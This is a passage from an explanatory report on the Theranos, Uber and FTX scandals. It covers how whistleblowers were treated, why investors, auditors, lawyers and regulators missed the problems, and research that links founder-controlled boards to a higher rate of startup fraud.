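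According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*, a jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022, and the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, he argued that the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful, so he had no crime to conceal. The Ninth Circuit ruled that a company can't authorise a break-in after it has happened. Sullivan also argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The judges did not decide whether someone without that duty can obstruct an inquiry just by staying silent, because Uber itself did have the duty and they had no reasonable doubt that the jury thought Sullivan had caused the company to break it. They upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List*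 for June 29, 2026, so the conviction stands.

Uber avoided prosecution under a July 2022 agreement in which it admitted that its staff had concealed the theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*. The office credited Uber's new managers for investigating and disclosing the theft promptly. Uber had already paid $148 million to settle with the states and promised the FTC to run a privacy program for 20 years.

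No growth target appears to have caused this concealment directly. Growth may partly explain why Uber left the same weakness in place for two years after the first theft, but the evidence at trial pointed to a simpler motive. Sullivan or his team wrote that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions" to the FTC, some of which were his own. He had been deputy general counsel as well as security chief since August 2016, so he was responsible both for finding security failures and for defending Uber's security record to its regulator. Disclosure would have required him to correct his own sworn testimony.

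### The defence that the rules were out of date

Uber's supporters can reasonably argue that many taxi rules protected taxi companies from competition, and that cities changed them only because Uber gave people something better. Portland offers some support for this. The city adopted permanent rules for app-based services within a year of suing Uber. It expected taxis and these services together to provide close to 7 million rides in 2017, after what it called a dramatic increase since 2014, though its population was also growing quickly. Passengers clearly wanted the service, but the number of rides doesn't measure its effects on traffic, safety or drivers' pay.

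Greyball probably contributed very little to this benefit. Portland changed its rules after a public dispute and a lawsuit, when Uber had stopped operating there. Uber might argue that inspectors in less welcoming cities would have driven it out before enough passengers had tried it to demand a new law, and that may be true of some places. But inspectors also check that drivers are insured and cars are safe. A company that hides its cars from inspectors evades those checks along with the ones that only protect taxi firms, and the public has to trust the company's opinion about which rules matter.

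Breaking a rule openly can hurt people too. A passenger injured by an uninsured driver is no better off because the company admitted it had no permit. But openness lets a city go to court while the harm is still small, and it lets investors and customers see the risks they are taking.

Theranos, too, could have challenged its regulator openly. Holmes maintained that its tests were "laboratory developed tests", which a laboratory creates for its own use and which the FDA had historically not regulated, and she was entitled to argue this with the agency. But according to the SEC, from late 2013 onward FDA officials repeatedly told her that they disagreed and Theranos needed their clearance or approval. She agreed to submit the technology for review, but continued to tell investors that she was doing so voluntarily because FDA approval was the "gold standard".

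Uber could not blame its concealment of the 2016 data theft on an outdated rule. Both sides in Sullivan's appeal accepted that the company had a duty to tell the FTC, and the drivers whose licence numbers the hackers had copied gained nothing from a year of silence. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, after Sullivan helped to cover up the theft, the same hackers broke into Lynda.com, an online training company, and tried to extort money from it too.

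## What happened to employees who raised concerns

Employees at all three companies reported serious problems to a manager, HR or a company lawyer, but the companies hardly ever investigated the reports properly. Outsiders learned about the problems at Theranos from a newspaper and a regulator, and about those at Uber from a blog post. At FTX, most of the complaints stayed hidden until after the bankruptcy.

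### Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung at Theranos

Tyler Shultz met Holmes in 2011 at the home of his grandfather George, the former secretary of state. He was studying biology and joined Theranos as an intern, then later as a full-time employee. He soon decided that the company's Edison analyzer could do nothing he couldn't do by hand with a pipette, according to Michigan Public's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022). He also found that Theranos ran its quality audits on commercial machines, not the Edison.

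Laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, analyzing samples supplied as a neutral check on their accuracy. The check means little if a laboratory tests these samples on one machine and its patients' samples on another. Mark Pandori, a laboratory director at Theranos from December 2013 to May 2014, shared Shultz's concern. When the laboratory ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, he saw large differences, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), the ruling on Holmes's and Balwani's appeals.

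Erika Cheung joined Theranos's laboratory in October 2013, soon after graduating from Berkeley. The next month, an Edison failed its vitamin D controls. The laboratory's rules barred her from testing patients on it, and she told her colleagues. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, Balwani replied by email calling the performance "beyond unacceptable", and Holmes asked whether a traditional machine could run the patient's sample and how quickly they could fix the problem. But an employee then left out some of the data so that the Edison appeared to pass, and the laboratory tested the sample on it.

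Cheung testified that outliers were often removed and that nobody had defined which results counted as outliers. Suppose the correct value for a control is 100, and a machine measures it six times and gets 70, 92, 98, 101, 107 and 140. The standard deviation is about 22% of the average, which would have failed the 15% limit that Theranos set for most tests. Without the 70 and the 140, it falls to about 6%, and the machine passes easily. The machine is no more accurate than before, and a patient may still get a bad reading.

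Cheung said the Edison failed half the time on thyroid and testosterone tests. Courthouse News Service reported that she told the jury patients might as well have flipped a coin. That comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a machine can narrowly fail a control and still give many patients a usable result. But a laboratory that followed its own rules would have had to stop testing repeatedly.

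On April 11, 2014, Shultz emailed Holmes that the company had doctored research and ignored failed controls. She forwarded the email to Balwani, who belittled Shultz's mathematics and knowledge of laboratory science and insulted him over his family connection, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Cheung took her concerns to Balwani that month. He asked what qualified her to raise them and whether she wanted to work at Theranos, and told her to get on with processing samples. She resigned the same month, and Shultz left after about eight months as a full-time employee.

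They had also warned George Shultz, a Theranos director. He told his grandson Tyler that Tyler was probably wrong, because Holmes had assured him that the company exceeded all regulatory standards. He took some time to accept that Tyler was right.

Shultz and Cheung also took their concerns outside the company. In 2014 Shultz complained under an alias to the New York officials who ran a proficiency-testing program that Theranos took part in, according to Longreads' *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company and His Family* (2016). In 2015 he and Cheung helped John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, who has said that he could not have published the story without them and Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director. Cheung also began talking to the federal laboratory regulators around that time. The regulators inspected Theranos that autumn, partly in response to complaints, quite possibly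 including hers.

Theranos hired private investigators to follow Shultz, and its lawyers tried to intimidate him. Cheung received a threatening letter from the company's lawyers, delivered by a man she thought had been following her. In Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, Shultz said his parents had urged him to leave quietly because they feared Holmes's power and connections. His family later pressed him to compromise with the company.

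Holmes testified that Theranos threatened to sue Cheung only to protect its trade secrets, Dark Daily reported. She admitted that Cheung's concerns had turned out to be right and that she had mishandled the response to the Journal. A company can reasonably keep its machine's design secret, but a regulator needs to know that the machine keeps failing its controls.

Holmes's lawyers also stressed that Cheung was a junior employee whose superiors had advanced degrees, and that accuracy was the laboratory director's job. But three laboratory directors, including Pandori, came to similar conclusions. Rosendorff came to doubt the Edison's accuracy and testified that managers were unwilling to do proper proficiency testing. Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes hired in 2016 to answer the federal inspectors, told her that the machines had apparently never worked. She blamed the laboratory's controls instead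 of the device.

Theranos made a better argument in January 2016, when it pointed out that inspectors had found nothing to support allegations that it cheated on proficiency tests or told staff to keep testing patients despite problems, according to BioSpace's *Federal Regulators Find Conditions at Theranos Lab That Pose “Immediate Jeopardy”*. But the same inspectors had just told the company that its laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy.

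### Susan Fowler at Uber

Susan Fowler joined Uber as an engineer in November 2015. On her first day with her new team, her manager sent her messages about looking for women to have sex with. She took screenshots and reported him to HR. Her February 2017 blog post, *Reflecting on one very, very strange year at Uber*, describes what followed.

Uber's HR department agreed that the messages Susan Fowler reported were sexual harassment but said that it was the man's first offense. Senior managers added that he was a "high performer", and he got a warning. Fowler could either change teams or stay and probably get a bad review from him. An HR representative told her that such a review would not count as retaliation because she had been given an option.

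Fowler later met other women who had reported the same manager, some of them before she joined. Several of them arranged separate meetings with HR. The HR representative who met Fowler told her that nobody else had complained about the manager. If Fowler's account is right, HR could treat every complaint as the first because each woman knew only about her own until they talked to each other.

Fowler continued to report incidents and suffered for it. Managers blocked her transfer to another team despite her perfect performance score. They lowered a later score after the official review, which made her ineligible for a Stanford graduate program that Uber was paying for. After she complained about a director's email, a personnel officer asked whether she had noticed that she was the common theme in all her reports. Less than a week later, her manager said he could fire her if she reported his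 own manager again. Fowler, who left that December, wrote that the personnel department and the chief technology officer both admitted the threat was illegal but did nothing.

Her post prompted action that a year of internal reports had not. Kalanick called the behaviour abhorrent, said it was the first he had heard of it and ordered an urgent investigation, according to a statement quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter in *Reflecting On One Very, Very Strange Year At Uber* (2017). If that is true, a complaint had reached the chief technology officer but not the chief executive.

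Besides the Covington review, Uber opened a 24-hour hotline and hired a second law firm, Perkins Coie, to investigate individual complaints. The firm looked into 215 complaints dating back to 2012, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Uber fires 20 employees following harassment investigation* (2017). Of these, 54 concerned discrimination, 47 sexual harassment, 45 unprofessional behaviour, 33 bullying and 36 other matters, according to General Counsel News' *Uber Fires 20 Employees After Harassment Probe*.

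By June 6, 2017, Uber had acted on 58 of the complaints, decided 100 needed no action, and left 57 open. It fired 20 people, including managers, and sent 31 others to counseling. Some of those fired had retaliated against employees who complained, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber cleans house to repair its tainted brand image*. The investigation of Fowler's own complaints was still under way. A week later, she called Uber's reforms "all optics" and said the company had shown her only "aggressive hostility", WRAL TechWire reported.

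The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on workplace discrimination, found reasonable cause to believe that Uber had permitted a culture of harassment and retaliation. That is weaker than a court's verdict, but it supports the main part of Fowler's account. Uber set up a $4.4 million fund to settle the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber to pay $4.4 million to settle federal sexual harassment probe* (2019). Two Uber directors had earlier said that harassment there was not "systemic", according to The Week's *Uber fires 20 employees after sexual harassment investigation*. Bobbie Wilson, the Perkins Coie partner who led the firm's review of Uber, said that its problems were not unusual for a technology company with more than 14,000 employees. She may be right about the number of complaints. Uber was paying her firm, but the firm had done similar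 work for the largest technology companies, so she could compare Uber with them. However, her defence doesn't address retaliation, which her own review had found.

### The settlements at FTX

FTX usually paid settlements to employees who raised concerns. The bankruptcy examiner counted seven whistleblowers and more than $25 million in settlements (Cleary, 2024, *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*). His account relies on an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for the bankrupt companies. FTX had kept no record of complaints, so the firm had to find them by reading every employee's severance agreement.

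| Who complained | What they alleged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of FTX's US exchange | Market manipulation and insider trading | $1.8 million settlement |
| Lawyer at Alameda | Poor governance, and handling customers' money without a licence | Fired; $2 million settlement |
| Compliance employee of the US exchange | Weak controls against money laundering | Fired after three months; settlement of about three years' salary |
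| Executive of the US exchange | Misleading regulators and investors | Resigned; settlement worth more than $16 million |
| "Whistleblower-5" | Mixing of customers' funds, and market manipulation | Fired; settled after the bankruptcy |
| "Whistleblower-6" | Market manipulation and a concealed relationship with Alameda | Offered $200,000; not settled before the bankruptcy |
| Pavel Pogodin, an outside lawyer | Money laundering and market manipulation, in a 2019 lawsuit | More than $3 million, partly to hire him |

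The Block's *FTX Group paid 25 million to settle whistleblowers claims including market manipulation* put the number of people at six, perhaps because one of the seven had received only an offer when FTX collapsed.

Daniel Friedberg, who was both Alameda's general counsel and the US exchange's chief compliance officer, handled most of these complaints. The lawyer who complained about Alameda was criticising Friedberg's client, and Friedberg fired that lawyer. The compliance employee who said that the US exchange had weak controls was criticising Friedberg's own department. Two other company lawyers helped him handle the complaints, as did Joseph Bankman, Bankman-Fried's father and a senior adviser to the group. Quinn Emanuel concluded that FTX's lawyers had settled the complaints without properly investigating them.

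The executive who received the largest settlement had written to Bankman-Fried, Singh and Friedberg about the company's problems. Friedberg told him he should not have written the letter and suggested he apologise to Bankman-Fried. Cleary doesn't name this executive. Brett Harrison, a former president of the US exchange, responded to the report by denying that he had received $16 million or signed a settlement, according to CryptoPotato's *FTX Paid $25M to Whistleblowers Before Collapse, Reveals Examiner's Report*. He said he had kept part of his shares under an exit agreement with standard confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

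FTX appears to have been buying silence with the $1.8 million settlement. The recipient had worked there for less than two months on a salary of $200,000 a year. FTX also hired that person's lawyer for five years at more than $200,000 a month, which would have come to over $12 million, and received only a three-page memo before the bankruptcy. The size of the settlement alone doesn't prove that FTX was buying silence, because a company may settle a weak claim to avoid a more expensive lawsuit, and FTX was generous to some departing employees who had raised no known complaint. Quinn Emanuel looked at six such payments, which ranged from $885,000 to nearly $12 million.

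The bankrupt companies have sued Friedberg over this and much else. The case was still pending in May 2024, so the claims about his motives were unproven. The evidence also doesn't show that everyone involved was hiding a fraud. Ryne Miller, a lawyer who helped with the settlements, had raised concerns about governance himself soon after he joined, and Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that he knew FTX was mixing customers' money with its own.

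### Why the warnings did not reach anyone who would act

Most of these complaints went to someone who worked for the accused, or who would look bad if the complaint was true. Balwani ran the laboratory's operations, so Cheung was asking him to agree that his own laboratory was unsafe. Uber's HR staff would have had to discipline a manager their superiors valued. People in these positions can dismiss a warning without being dishonest, just by giving a colleague the benefit of the doubt, and then nobody above them hears the warning.

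Secrecy and money could then keep the complaint from reaching more people. Cheung risked a lawsuit if she talked, and a former FTX employee who had settled had little reason to keep pressing the complaint. FTX's main exchange also had no independent director for staff to turn to. Pogodin's allegations were at least in a public court file, but after the settlement nobody was left to pursue the case.

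A route to the board, such as the one Covington proposed for Uber's compliance staff, would help only if the directors checked what they heard. George Shultz, a Theranos director, was warned directly by his grandson Tyler but relied on Elizabeth Holmes's assurances. He could have asked Pandori, who ran the laboratory and had similar doubts.

Complaints can also be mistaken or malicious, so a company should not simply believe them. Of the 158 Uber complaints that had an outcome by June 2017, 58 led to action and 100 did not. Some of the 100 may have been true but minor, or impossible to prove, but punishing everyone named in a complaint would probably have been unfair to some people. Ignoring every complaint would have left the problems behind the other 58 unaddressed.

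The complainant's character is also a poor guide to whether a complaint is true. Two law firms concluded that FTX had good cause to fire Whistleblower-5 for inappropriate conduct. A manager could easily have disregarded, for that reason, an allegation about customers' money, which Bankman-Fried was later found at trial to have misused on a huge scale. FTX could have tested the allegation with a simple reconciliation, whoever had made it.

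## Why investors, auditors, lawyers and regulators missed the problems

Investors, auditors, outside lawyers and regulators all had chances to find the problems, and they were harder for a founder to dismiss than a junior employee was. But most of them relied on information from the founder or had the right to examine only one part of the company.

### What a private company has to disclose

Public companies must publish audited annual accounts and quarterly reports for their shareholders. A private company avoids this by selling its shares mainly to wealthy people and institutions, whom the law presumes able to look after themselves. It sends the SEC a short notice of the sale, and the buyers get any other information they negotiate for. If the company lies to them, a fraud case usually comes only after the money is gone.

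Under these rules, investors see audited accounts only if one of them insists. An investor putting in a lot of money can usually insist, but may not want to if the founder has other offers.

### What Theranos showed its investors

Theranos raised $700 million between late 2013 and 2015 in much the same way each time, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018) against Holmes. Potential investors met her, usually at headquarters, and often watched a demonstration of the analyzer. Theranos also sent them a binder of documents. The SEC lists financial projections among the usual contents, but not audited accounts.

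The binder and the demonstration seemed to offer several kinds of evidence, but nearly all of it came from Holmes or her staff:

| What investors saw | Where it came from | How an investor could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| A finger-prick test at headquarters | Theranos often ran the sample on another company's machine | Bring an expert and follow the sample to the machine |
| Three reports on drug trials, with drug companies' logos | Theranos employees wrote two of them | Telephone the drug companies |
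| Articles in The Wall Street Journal, Wired and Fortune | Interviews with Holmes | Ask the reporters what they had tested |
| A letter saying contracts had paid for the company's growth | Holmes; most of the money came from investors | Ask for the contracts and the payments |
| Projected revenue of over $100 million for 2014 | Balwani | Ask for bank statements |

The press articles were especially misleading because they looked like outside opinions. Fortune wrote in June 2014 that Theranos bought no analyzers from other companies. Holmes, who had given the magazine long interviews, put the article in the binder.

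In August 2015 Elizabeth Holmes gave a potential investor in Theranos a document that reported revenue of $108 million for 2014, about a thousand times the true figure. It forecast $240 million for 2015, although earlier investors had seen a forecast of about $1 billion. Anyone who compared the two forecasts would have noticed the drop of about three-quarters, but different investors had received them at different times.

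One outside firm, hired by Theranos to value its common stock, did have the correct revenue figure. Startups usually order such valuations to set the price of employees' share options, so they have no reason to exaggerate. The firm had no obvious reason to compare its figures with those in the investors' binder.

Existing shareholders could have objected in early 2014, when Holmes asked them to approve super-voting shares for her. They had only a few days to decide, and they agreed.

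### What Walgreens and the grocery chain asked

Walgreens planned to put Theranos's machines in its shops, so it had more reason than most investors to test them. Its executives did raise sensible legal objections about FDA approval and whether each shop would need laboratory certification. The resulting two-phase plan kept the unapproved machines out of the shops.

This check was useful, but it covered permission to use the analyzer, not whether the analyzer worked. To judge whether it worked, Walgreens relied on Holmes's presentations and on demonstrations that Theranos ran itself. Comparing the executives' results with an ordinary laboratory's would have tested their accuracy. But it might not have exposed the substitution, because a modified commercial machine could have produced reasonable results, so Walgreens needed to see which machine each sample went into.

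The grocery chain's general counsel came closer to the right question by asking about a rumour that the analyzers had technical problems. Holmes and Balwani, who had the most to lose from an honest answer, replied, according to the SEC, that there were no problems and that the analyzer could do 90% of the tests doctors usually order.

The map of Walgreens shops then became a large part of the presentation to investors, who could easily have assumed that a national pharmacy chain had tested the technology.

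### Why investors relied on each other

Suppose ten investors each do a check that has a 30% chance of uncovering a fraud. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If only the first investor checks and the other nine trust its reputation, the chance is 70%. In both cases, the tenth investor sees nine respected names and can't easily tell how many of them checked. Real checks aren't fully independent, because ten investors who ask the same founder the same question will probably get the same answer.

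A fund can reasonably rely on others to check a company. Suppose it wants to invest $10 million, and 2% of similar companies are frauds that would lose it the whole investment. A perfect check would save the fund $200,000 on average. But if it expects to make $3 million on the deal, and insisting on the check creates a 10% chance that the founder takes someone else's money, the check costs it $300,000 on average, so the fund is better off skipping it. This calculation leaves out the people who may lose money or get a wrong test result because nobody checked.

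FTX was itself a hasty investor. Ray (2022) told Congress that its new management had found incomplete paperwork for nearly 500 investments. Cleary, the bankruptcy examiner, found that FTX's in-house lawyers repeatedly told three outside law firms to do little or no checking before FTX bought a stake, and that all three complied. One of the firms had remarked internally on how "light" FTX's approach was. FTX was an extreme case because it was spending customers' money, but those selling it stakes had little reason to complain about the lack of checking.

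FTX's investors had accounts signed by auditors, which Theranos's binder lacked. The SEC alleged that FTX provided the audit reports in connection with a sale of its shares, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Enters Proposed Consent Judgments with Prager Metis to Resolve Separate Actions* (2024). The SEC also accused Bankman-Fried of hiding from investors how much FTX depended on Alameda and the fact that much of Alameda's collateral consisted of tokens linked to FTX. Investors would have needed Alameda's accounts to check this.

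### The audits of FTX

An auditor tests a company's accounts against outside evidence, such as contracts and letters from banks, and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. Ray found that two of the four groups of FTX companies received such opinions for 2021. Armanino audited the group containing the US exchange, and Prager Metis audited the one containing the main exchange. Cleary lists no auditor for Alameda Research itself, although a small firm audited one of its subsidiaries in Hong Kong.

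This left a gap where the customers' money had gone. According to the main exchange's books, Alameda owed it $1.2 billion. An auditor would normally ask the borrower to confirm such a debt and then look for evidence that the borrower could repay it. The exchange's auditor only asked Bankman-Fried, who controlled both companies, to confirm the debt.

Cleary's account of the audits again draws on Quinn Emanuel, which had a reason to look for faults because it was investigating possible claims for the bankrupt companies. Quinn Emanuel found that the main exchange's auditor had identified the separation of customers' assets as a significant fraud risk but failed to investigate many unusual transactions that would have shown FTX was mixing customers' money with other funds.

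The US exchange's auditor recognized a similar danger in the more than $200 million that the exchange owed its customers, but it completed only one of the four tests it had planned for that figure. Many of the auditor's employees were close to people at FTX, including Friedberg, the lawyer who handled most of the staff complaints. The auditor nevertheless wrote draft letters to the company describing the lack of internal controls as a "material weakness". The US exchange dismissed it in September 2022. By then it had approved the 2020 and 2021 accounts in opinions that outsiders could see, unlike the draft letters.

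The SEC (2024) charged Prager Metis with negligence over two audit reports on FTX. It alleged that the firm had not properly considered whether it had the skill and staff for the job, or understood the extra risk from FTX's ties to Alameda. Prager paid a $745,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Ray had warned the court in 2022 against relying on the audited accounts. According to CoinGeek, he had never come across Prager before and pointed out that its website advertised the first accounting-firm headquarters in a virtual world.

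### What FTX's outside lawyers knew

FTX and its related companies used at least 145 law firms before the bankruptcy. Quinn Emanuel found that the companies hired these firms haphazardly and gave most of them small, separate tasks, so few could have seen the whole business. For example, three firms advised on whistleblowers' allegations, mostly by helping with settlements, and FTX asked none of them to investigate whether the allegations were true.

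Cleary calls the exception "Law Firm-1". The ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* identified it as Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley firm. Fenwick earned more than $22 million from the FTX group between 2018 and 2022, and two of its lawyers, one of them Friedberg, left to take senior legal jobs at the group. Quinn Emanuel found that Fenwick's lawyers were directly involved in "founder loans" that moved at least $2 billion around the group and into executives' personal accounts. It found that they were also directly involved in efforts to hide from regulators and investors how close FTX and Alameda were.

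Working on a transaction doesn't prove that a lawyer knew it was part of a fraud. Much of the evidence that might settle the question is gone, because Fenwick's lawyers often used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. By the time of Cleary's report in May 2024, Fenwick had handed over 144 chats, only 18 of which still contained messages. Fenwick replied that it stood behind its work and that the report made no finding of wrongdoing against it.

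In its report, Quinn Emanuel found no evidence of misconduct by other firms, including Morrison & Foerster, Hogan Lovells and Paul Hastings. Skadden raised numerous concerns about FTX's undisclosed political contributions shortly before the bankruptcy.

Sullivan & Cromwell had worked for FTX before becoming its bankruptcy counsel, so critics doubted its independence. Cleary found no sign that the firm had known of the fraud, but he recommended a closer look at its advice on Bankman-Fried's purchase of a large stake in Robinhood, a share-trading app. Bankman-Fried had been willing to be named in the public filing but did not want Alameda named. The firm's lawyers thought this was a rich client's ordinary wish for privacy. Cleary found their explanation credible, and his second report cleared them of ignoring red flags, according to The Block's *Examiner finds Sullivan & Cromwell didn't ignore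 'red flags'* (2024). Wealthy people often want privacy for lawful reasons, and a law firm that treated every such request as suspicious would have few wealthy clients.

### The customers' settlements with Fenwick and Prager Metis

FTX's customers sued both firms. In May 2026 Fenwick agreed to pay them $54 million and Prager $11.75 million, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million* (2026). Fenwick said it had not known about the fraud and denied any wrongdoing. The customers' lawyers told the judge that continuing the case would be slow and risky, the ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West reaches $54M deal to settle FTX litigation* reported. The two payments total less than 1% of the $8 billion that customers lost, though the bankrupt companies have separately returned more than $5 billion to creditors.

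The settlements needed approval from Judge K. Michael Moore in Miami. As of August 6, 2026, he had not given even preliminary approval, and some customers had objected, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order*. The objectors had brought their own cases against Fenwick, several of its lawyers and eleven people who allegedly worked for Prager. The panel, which decides where related federal lawsuits are heard, sent those cases to Moore as well.

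### Gaps between regulators

Theranos took advantage of a gap between two agencies. The FDA reviews medical devices that manufacturers sell, while CMS inspects the laboratories that use them. Holmes claimed that Theranos ran only laboratory developed tests, which would have kept it out of FDA review because a laboratory that invents a test for its own use sells no device. The FDA disagreed from late 2013, but Theranos kept testing patients while they discussed the question. CMS had jurisdiction throughout, but its inspectors did not visit the laboratory for most of that period.

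FTX kept its largest business outside the United States, in Antigua and the Bahamas. Americans were supposed to use a separate, much smaller exchange, but even there no federal agency supervised ordinary trading in coins. The SEC oversees securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees derivatives, and the states license businesses that move money.

The US exchange had ordered its audits to support an application for one of these state licences, so the state officials would have been relying on an auditor that had accepted Bankman-Fried's word about some debts within the group.

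In March 2022 the US exchange also applied for a licence in New York. Its outside lawyers worried that it had marked its risk policies as "final" without reviewing them properly, but they filed the application as instructed. New York had not granted the licence by the time FTX collapsed, perhaps because regulators had doubts or perhaps because they were slow. FTX also looked into a licence for trading derivatives, but found that the available routes might expose Alameda's trading to regulators, so it lobbied to change the rules.

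Regulators also depend on lawyers to supply the documents they request. The SEC and the CFTC both requested records from Alameda about its dealings with other cryptocurrency companies. One of Alameda's law firms left out a document that, according to a lawyer's notes, raised a "worry about market manipulation issues". Quinn Emanuel could not find the document, so it is unclear whether Alameda's law firm had a good reason to leave it out.

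Uber had a different regulator for almost every issue. City officials handled its taxi licences, the FTC its data security and the states its self-driving cars. A city that caught Uber dodging inspectors couldn't easily learn that it was doing the same elsewhere. Uber could also move to a place with looser rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because it had no testing permit, and it sent the cars to Arizona, which didn't require one.

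### How each company was exposed

The Wall Street Journal and federal laboratory inspectors exposed Theranos with information that Holmes did not control, which came from former employees and the laboratory's records. Earlier reporters had mostly interviewed Holmes. The Journal itself had published a flattering article about the company in September 2013, two years before Carreyrou's first story.

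Uber was already often in the news when Susan Fowler published her post in February 2017. Her account was too detailed for the company to easily dismiss her as one unhappy employee, and the Greyball story and Waymo's lawsuit followed within weeks. Uber's investors had known that the company fought regulators, but now they could see several serious problems at once, and by June some of the largest investors had turned against Kalanick.

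FTX failed within days once outsiders saw Alameda's finances. On November 2, 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet, which showed that much of the hedge fund's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had created. Prosecutors later showed the jury a balance sheet for the second quarter of 2022 that listed $14.6 billion in Alameda assets, including $5.8 billion in FTT and about $1 billion in three other tokens connected with Bankman-Fried.

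A token's market price can be almost meaningless when one holder owns most of the supply. Suppose a company creates 100 million tokens and sells 3 million of them at $5 each. It has raised $15 million, but it can claim that the other 97 million are worth $485 million at the market price. If it tried to sell them, the price would collapse long before it found enough buyers. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that she had at first left FTT off the balance sheet because including it would be "somewhat misleading".

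FTX also helped keep up the price of FTT. It spent about $462 million, nearly a third of its revenue, on buying and destroying FTT, which made the remaining tokens scarcer. Bankman-Fried told Ellison to have Alameda buy more when the price fell too far, partly because a low price could endanger Alameda's loans.

On November 6, the head of Binance, a rival exchange, said it would sell all its FTT. Ellison publicly offered to buy the tokens for $22 each, which held the price for a while, but so many others were selling that she and Bankman-Fried gave up supporting the price. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11, nine days after the CoinDesk article.

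Some of FTX's lawyers knew about the weakness in Alameda's finances almost three years before the leak. In December 2019, Bankman-Fried wrote to members of Fenwick that Alameda held a lot of FTT and could not sell it at market value "without crashing the market". Cleary reports no evidence that Fenwick knew FTX was manipulating the price. But Quinn Emanuel concluded that Fenwick's lawyers would have understood the risk to the group's solvency, which customers learned about only from the leak.

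## How often founder control goes with fraud

Theranos, FTX and Uber are famous because they went wrong. All three had powerful founders, but so do plenty of companies that never deceive anyone. Among American startups whose boards researchers could reconstruct, founders had control about half the time. At that rate, three startups picked at random would all have founder-controlled boards about one time in eight, even if founder control had nothing to do with failure.

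To find out whether founder control matters, researchers also need to study startups that did not fail. *Criminal Deception in Silicon Valley* (2026), for example, uses prosecuted cases to trace how founders' deceptions grow more elaborate as their companies fall further short of expectations. This helps explain how a fraud develops, but without honest companies for comparison, it can't show which startups are more likely to commit one.

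### Counting fraud in 79,000 startups

Dyck and colleagues provide such a comparison. The February 2026 version of their paper covers 614 venture-backed American startups, founded since 2000, that faced allegations of fraud. Theranos and FTX are both among them. Some startups appear in more than one source:

| Source of the allegation | Startups |
|---|---|
| Shareholder class actions, mostly soon after the company went public | 204 |
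| Other lawsuits, excluding those dismissed or withdrawn | 200 |
| SEC cases | 124 |
| Dismissed or withdrawn lawsuits | 85 |
| Criminal cases | 77 |
| News reports only | 17 |

They then built a year-by-year record of 78,852 startups. Each record runs from the company's founding until a fraud began or, if none did, until the company closed, was sold or went public. That gave them about 769,000 company-years, and a fraud began in 519 of these, or roughly one in 1,500. (The other cases lacked a usable date.)

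Next they estimated how the chance of a fraud beginning in a given year varied with the company's governance. They allowed for its industry, age, valuation, board size and the money it had raised. They counted a board as founder-controlled if founders and other executives held more than half of the seats, or exactly half while investors held fewer. The percentages below are relative to the average rate for all startups:

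| Feature of the startup | Difference in fraud |
|---|---|
| Founder-controlled board | 88% more |
| Investors own 10 percentage points less | 22% more |
| Investors' right to be paid first exceeds what they put in, for 10 points more of the money raised | 15% more |
| One more investor than the average of 3.8 | 8.4% more |
| 10 points more of the investors are hedge funds, individuals or others outside traditional venture capital | 8.4% more |
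| Only one founder | 18% more |

Each extra investor has less effect as the number of investors grows. Going from 50 investors to 51 adds only about 0.7%, so having roughly 600 investors, as FTX did, was not hundreds of times worse than having a handful.

Valuation also strongly predicted fraud. A 10% higher valuation went with about 28% more fraud. High expectations may push founders to exaggerate, but highly valued companies may also simply attract more lawsuits.

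Dyck and colleagues report that governance predicts fraud 5.6 times as well as founders' characteristics do, but both predict it poorly. The governance measures explain about 0.016% of the variation in when fraud begins, and the founders' characteristics about 0.003%. An investor could not use the governance results to pick out the next Theranos. The low figures don't make those results wrong, since rare events are always hard to predict. The founders' characteristics were also crude measures. They covered whether a founder worked alone or had started a company before, and the founders' education, sex and age. None of these measures honesty, so a founder's character might still matter a great deal.

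### Most founder-controlled startups have no detected fraud

About 1.85% of the startups that had raised at least $10 million had a detected fraud at some point. Suppose the rate without founder control is 1.5%. An increase of 88% would bring it to 2.8%:

| Of every 1,000 startups | Detected fraud | No detected fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Without founder control | 15 | 985 |
| With founder control | 28 | 972 |

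Thirteen extra frauds per thousand companies matter to an industry with tens of thousands of startups. But founder control alone is a poor reason to suspect any particular company. Even if outsiders detected only one fraud in three, more than 900 of the 1,000 founder-controlled startups would have committed no fraud.

The 88% is also the highest of several estimates. It falls when Dyck and colleagues change which companies or cases they include:

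| Companies and cases included | Extra fraud with a founder-controlled board |
|---|---|
| All | 88% |
| Without cryptocurrency companies | 75% |
| Without dismissed suits and news-only allegations | 70% |
| Only startups that had raised at least $10 million | 52% |
| Without class actions | 47% |

For the larger startups in the worked example, 52% is the better figure, and it would mean about 23 frauds per thousand instead of 28. But the estimate without class actions is uncertain. Its margin of error runs from slightly less fraud under founder control to about twice as much, compared with about 35% to 140% more for the full sample.

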